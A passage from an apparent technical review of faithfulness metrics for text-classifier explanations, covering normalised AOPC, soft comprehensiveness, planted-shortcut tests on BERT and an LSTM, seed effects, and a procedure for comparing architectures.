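
normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's version, perfect explanations of the two linear models both have a comprehensiveness of 1, and the score of the flawed ranking for the concentrated model drops to 0.77.

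For short texts, an exhaustive search finds the exact limits. Edin and colleagues put its cost at N! runs of the classifier, which is 479 million for a text of 12 words. However, those orders produce only 4,096 different masked texts, so a program that stores the outputs could do the search much more cheaply. Longer texts need an approximation, and they use beam search:

1. Mask each word on its own and keep the B words that change the output most.
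2. Extend each of these partial orders by every remaining word, and keep the B orders with the largest total change so far.
3. Repeat until every order includes all the words. The best one gives the upper limit.
4. Run the search again, keeping the smallest changes, to find the lower limit.

The beam size, B, starts at 1 and doubles until the limits settle. A beam of 5 was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000, possibly because some of its words affect the prediction only when several are removed together. With a beam of 5, BERT took about a minute on one A100 graphics processor for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. At that speed, 1,000 full-length texts would take about a week.

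### What normalising changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve published classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using eight attribution methods. On 339 very short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and about 0.8 for one BERT classifier. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible score for the RoBERTa classifier but a poor one for the BERT classifier. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on IMDB reviews and the BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

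Normalising could also change which models and methods score best. The table compares the raw and normalised rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
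| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising the scores mostly changed the ranking of the models and had little effect on the ranking of the methods. The largest change was for comprehensiveness on AG News, where the correlation between the rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues write that this pattern holds on every dataset, but for sufficiency on SNLI, the order of the models stayed the same while that of the methods changed slightly. The AG News and SNLI figures also come from only three models each, so swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

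They list eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC between models, including Chen and Ji's study of word masks, Hase and colleagues' study of placeholders, and *Enjoy the Salience*. They suspect that flip fractions have the same weakness as raw AOPC, which agrees with Crothers and colleagues' advice against comparing models this way.

Some differences between models remained after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues think that words interact more in that RoBERTa than attribution methods assume.

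### Limits of normalised scores

Normalising gives the two linear models the same score, so it removes the difference that the keyword question is about. The normalised score measures the quality of the ranking. The upper limit is more informative about how a model depends on its words, but it also varies with interactions and margins.

Interactions can also worsen normalised scores. In the OR model, a ranking with perfect comprehensiveness cannot also have the best possible sufficiency. Its normalised sufficiency is 0.27, where 0 is perfect. In the AND model, it is at least 0.64. A model with many interactions may therefore score badly on either measure even when no single ranking could do better on both. If all the words have equal weight and don't interact, every order gives the same AOPC, so the upper and lower limits are equal and the normalised score is undefined (zero divided by zero).

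The search for the limits may also work better on one architecture than on another, which would cause a problem similar to that of unequal rankings. Like the searches by Hase and colleagues, it may pick masked texts that lower confidence only because they are unfamiliar to the classifier. A classifier that handles placeholders badly could have a high upper limit for that reason alone.

GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text token. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on SNLI were then close together. The researchers suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. They didn't test any recurrent networks, but the method needs only a classifier's outputs, so someone could apply it to an LSTM.

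### Empty-text baselines and soft scores

A cheaper correction compares the fall in output with the fall for an empty text. Zhao and Aletras take it from a 2020 paper by Carton and colleagues. Let p be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, p₀ the probability when all the word vectors are zero, and p₋ the probability without the top-ranked words. When both differences are positive,

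normalised comprehensiveness = (p − p₋) / (p − p₀).

If the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.60 without the top-ranked words and 0.50 for the empty text, the score is (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 0.78. Dividing by the second difference corrects for how far the output can fall, but not for the number of cues. The output of both linear models falls from 1 to 0, so their scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90. The correction is also unreliable when the predicted class is the classifier's default answer, because the probabilities for the full and empty texts are then almost equal and the denominator is close to zero.

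Zhao and Aletras propose "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that don't remove whole words. For comprehensiveness, each number in a word's vector becomes zero with a probability equal to the word's importance score, so important words lose more of their content. For sufficiency, each number stays unchanged with that probability. This is meant to keep the altered text closer to the text the classifier was trained on.

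The measures were tested by counting how often each one gave a better score to a real attribution method than to random attributions. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. A coin toss would give 50%, so even soft comprehensiveness is weak evidence about a single text. Ties probably explain why some figures are below 50%, since the formulas set negative changes to zero.

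*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) later used both ordinary and soft scores to compare models in five languages, dividing each score by that of a random ranking. For French, ordinary comprehensiveness was 1.510 for a French RoBERTa and 1.055 for the multilingual XLM-R, but soft comprehensiveness was 1.095 and 1.099. Most other gaps between models also nearly vanished with soft scores. The gaps may have shrunk because soft scores are fairer or because they detect less. Many soft scores were close to 1, the score of a random ranking, which fits the second explanation.

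Tokenisation explained much of the gap in the ordinary scores. In English, XLM-R's tokeniser split 26.1% of words into pieces, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa's. When the researchers gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa's tokeniser and matching word vectors, its average comprehensiveness on the French tasks rose from 1.055 to 1.370, about 70% of the way to the French model's score. Tokenisation also differs between an LSTM that takes whole words as input and a BERT that takes subwords. Model size may matter too, since the gap in sufficiency between XLM-R and the monolingual RoBERTas nearly doubled with a larger XLM-R.

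### Planted shortcuts in BERT and an LSTM

With real text, nobody knows the correct ranking. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created texts for which they did know it. They invented new tokens, inserted them into film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and set the labels according to one of three rules:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a particular second token is also present.
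- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

They added these texts to the original training data, making it 20% larger, and trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM with pretrained word vectors. Both were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts with planted tokens. The same networks trained without the added texts scored 50% on this test, so the rest of each text did not help them classify it. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

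The researchers then measured the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens, using the top word for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The table shows their results averaged over three datasets.

| Method | LSTM, single token (%) | LSTM, two tokens (%) | LSTM, ordered pair (%) | BERT, single token (%) | BERT, two tokens (%) | BERT, ordered pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
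| Gradient length | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

Gradient length works almost perfectly for BERT but often misses one of two tokens in the LSTM, while gradient times input does well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. A top-k test that used either method for both networks would therefore compare a good ranking with a poor one. LIME performs most evenly across the two networks here, although it did poorly for BERT on long reviews in the study by Chen, Zheng and Ji. A planted token that determines the label by itself is easier to find than one natural cue among many, and Bastings and colleagues gave LIME 3,000 masked copies of each text. With only 100 copies, LIME did much worse on the long reviews, finding 44% of the ordered pairs in BERT instead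 of 71%.

For BERT, LIME usually ranked words better when its placeholder was the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues had replaced some words with the unknown-word token during fine-tuning, and they suggest that this trained that token but not the mask token. So a placeholder from pretraining isn't always the best choice for a fine-tuned classifier.

These results come from a single training run of each model. They also don't cover redundant cues, since every planted text has exactly one decisive cue. An experimenter could extend the method by planting two or five tokens that each indicate the same class. Testing the classifier on texts with one of these tokens at a time would show whether each is enough to determine its prediction, and a masking test on texts with all of them should then find how many are.

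### The effect of random starting weights

Even two copies of the same architecture can give different explanations. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller distilled versions on four datasets. They trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pretrained network. The two copies made the same prediction 88% to 98% of the time.

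For texts where the copies agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared each copy's top quarter of words by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists would score about 14%. SHAP averaged 65%, meaning the copies shared about four in five top words, and integrated gradients averaged 56%. They suggest redundancy as one cause of the differences.

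They also measured flip fractions by replacing words with the unknown-word token. On IMDB, with words ranked by SHAP, BERT's prediction changed after 10% of the words on average and RoBERTa's after 19%, although the models had similar accuracies of 92% and 95%. If the flip fraction showed how many words a model relies on, RoBERTa would rely on nearly twice as many as BERT. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between BERT and an LSTM.

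Zafar and colleagues' most useful control was a classifier that hadn't learned the task, a fine-tuned BERT whose top layers they had replaced with random ones. On IMDB, its predictions changed after 9% of the words were removed in SHAP's order, compared with 42% in random order. A small flip fraction therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has learned to rely on a few keywords. Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing such scores with those of an untrained model.

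Scores for larger units of text may be more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) ran the same tests on whole sentences. With SHAP and BERT on IMDB, the top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical for both copies in 53% of reviews. Sentence scores can't identify keywords, but they can show whether two classifiers use the same parts of a long text.

### How recent studies compare models

Normalising is still not routine. For example, Firmawan and Darnoto's July 2026 paper, *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, ranked four transformers by how much their confidence changed when mask tokens replaced the top words. These are the results for SHAP's top five words on IMDB.

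| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average change in confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 91.3 | 38.5 |
| BERT | 92.8 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 | 47.1 |
| DeBERTa | 95.6 | 49.3 |

Firmawan and Darnoto conclude that DeBERTa has the most faithful explanations. The same figures would mean that DeBERTa relies on the fewest keywords under the reasoning that Yang and colleagues applied to BERT and the LSTM. The data are consistent with both interpretations. The changes in confidence after masking also follow the order of the models' accuracy, so a difference in confidence before masking could account for them. Firmawan and Darnoto used one random seed and no random-masking baseline, and they counted rises in confidence as well as falls.

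The same test produced smaller changes on tweets. We would expect this, as with the Wikipedia comments, because only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech. Firmawan and Darnoto instead attribute the smaller changes to informal language, which they say spreads the evidence over more words. A classifier that always answered "not hate speech" would be right 94.2% of the time, more often than any of the four models. These figures are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about how the models use words.

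Explanation scores are also hard to compare across image model architectures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ranks a small vision transformer first for faithfulness and two convolutional networks last, almost the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. However, it describes faithfulness as a property of the model and explanation method together. It paired the transformer with an attention-based method, so the transformer's lead could come from either the model or the method.

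Other recent work shows a mixture of approaches:

- *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses AOPC-based comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study language models with some attention layers removed. Removing layers can change the limits of AOPC as well as the quality of the explanations.
- *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports the area between the two perturbation curves. This would be 0.20 for the spread linear model and 0.44 for the concentrated one, so it has the same weakness as AOPC.
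- *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks attribution methods separately for an LSTM and a transformer, by ten measures. This avoids the problem, because it never compares one classifier's score with the other's.
- Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, cites normalised AOPC as a way to compare models. She adds that removing words can still create unusual inputs and take away useful context.

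### Measuring the spread of importance

Edin and colleagues recommend measuring reliance on few or many inputs with entropy instead of letting it influence a faithfulness score. Let aᵢ be the attribution score of word i, and let pᵢ be its share of the total importance, |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over the words.

The effective number of words is e^H, which equals m when m words share the importance equally. It is 3.6 for the linear model whose importance is spread out and 2.2 for the one whose importance is concentrated.

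Small errors in the scores can inflate the effective number on long texts. Suppose one keyword holds half of the total importance and noise spreads the other half evenly over the remaining words. The effective number is then 6 in a ten-word text and 20 in a hundred-word text. Entropy also doesn't measure how words combine. SHAP gives the OR and AND models identical scores, so both have an effective number of 3.7, even though removing one input from each pair changes only the AND model's output.

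### A procedure for comparing an LSTM with a transformer

No single score corrects for all these problems, but an experimenter can control for most of them:

1. **Match the classifiers.** Train both on the same texts, cut at the same word, and choose versions with similar accuracy. Test them on texts that both classify correctly. Mask whole words, including all the subword tokens of a word.
2. **Make masking familiar.** Use masked fine-tuning for both, with the same range of masking rates. Then mask every word and record each classifier's default answer, and report texts whose prediction never changes separately.
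3. **Test the method on planted cues.** Plant a known number of cues in extra copies of the data, and check that the masking test finds that number in both architectures.
4. **Use several attribution methods and random seeds.** Compare the classifiers under the most damaging ranking for each, and report how much the results vary between seeds. Include a version of each classifier with untrained top layers.
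5. **Subtract random masking.** Mask equal numbers of random words many times, and show both curves as well as the difference. This removes damage that any masking would cause, but not the effect of interactions or margins.
6. **Report counts and percentages.** Give the number of words whose masking changes the prediction and their share of the text. Do the same for the number that suffice when everything else is hidden.
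7. **Normalise the AOPC.** Increase the beam until the limits stop moving, separately for each classifier. Report the normalised score as a measure of ranking quality, and give the upper and lower limits beside it.
8. **Report the spread of importance separately.** Calculate the entropy with the same attribution methods on texts of equal length, and compare it with the entropy for the untrained versions.
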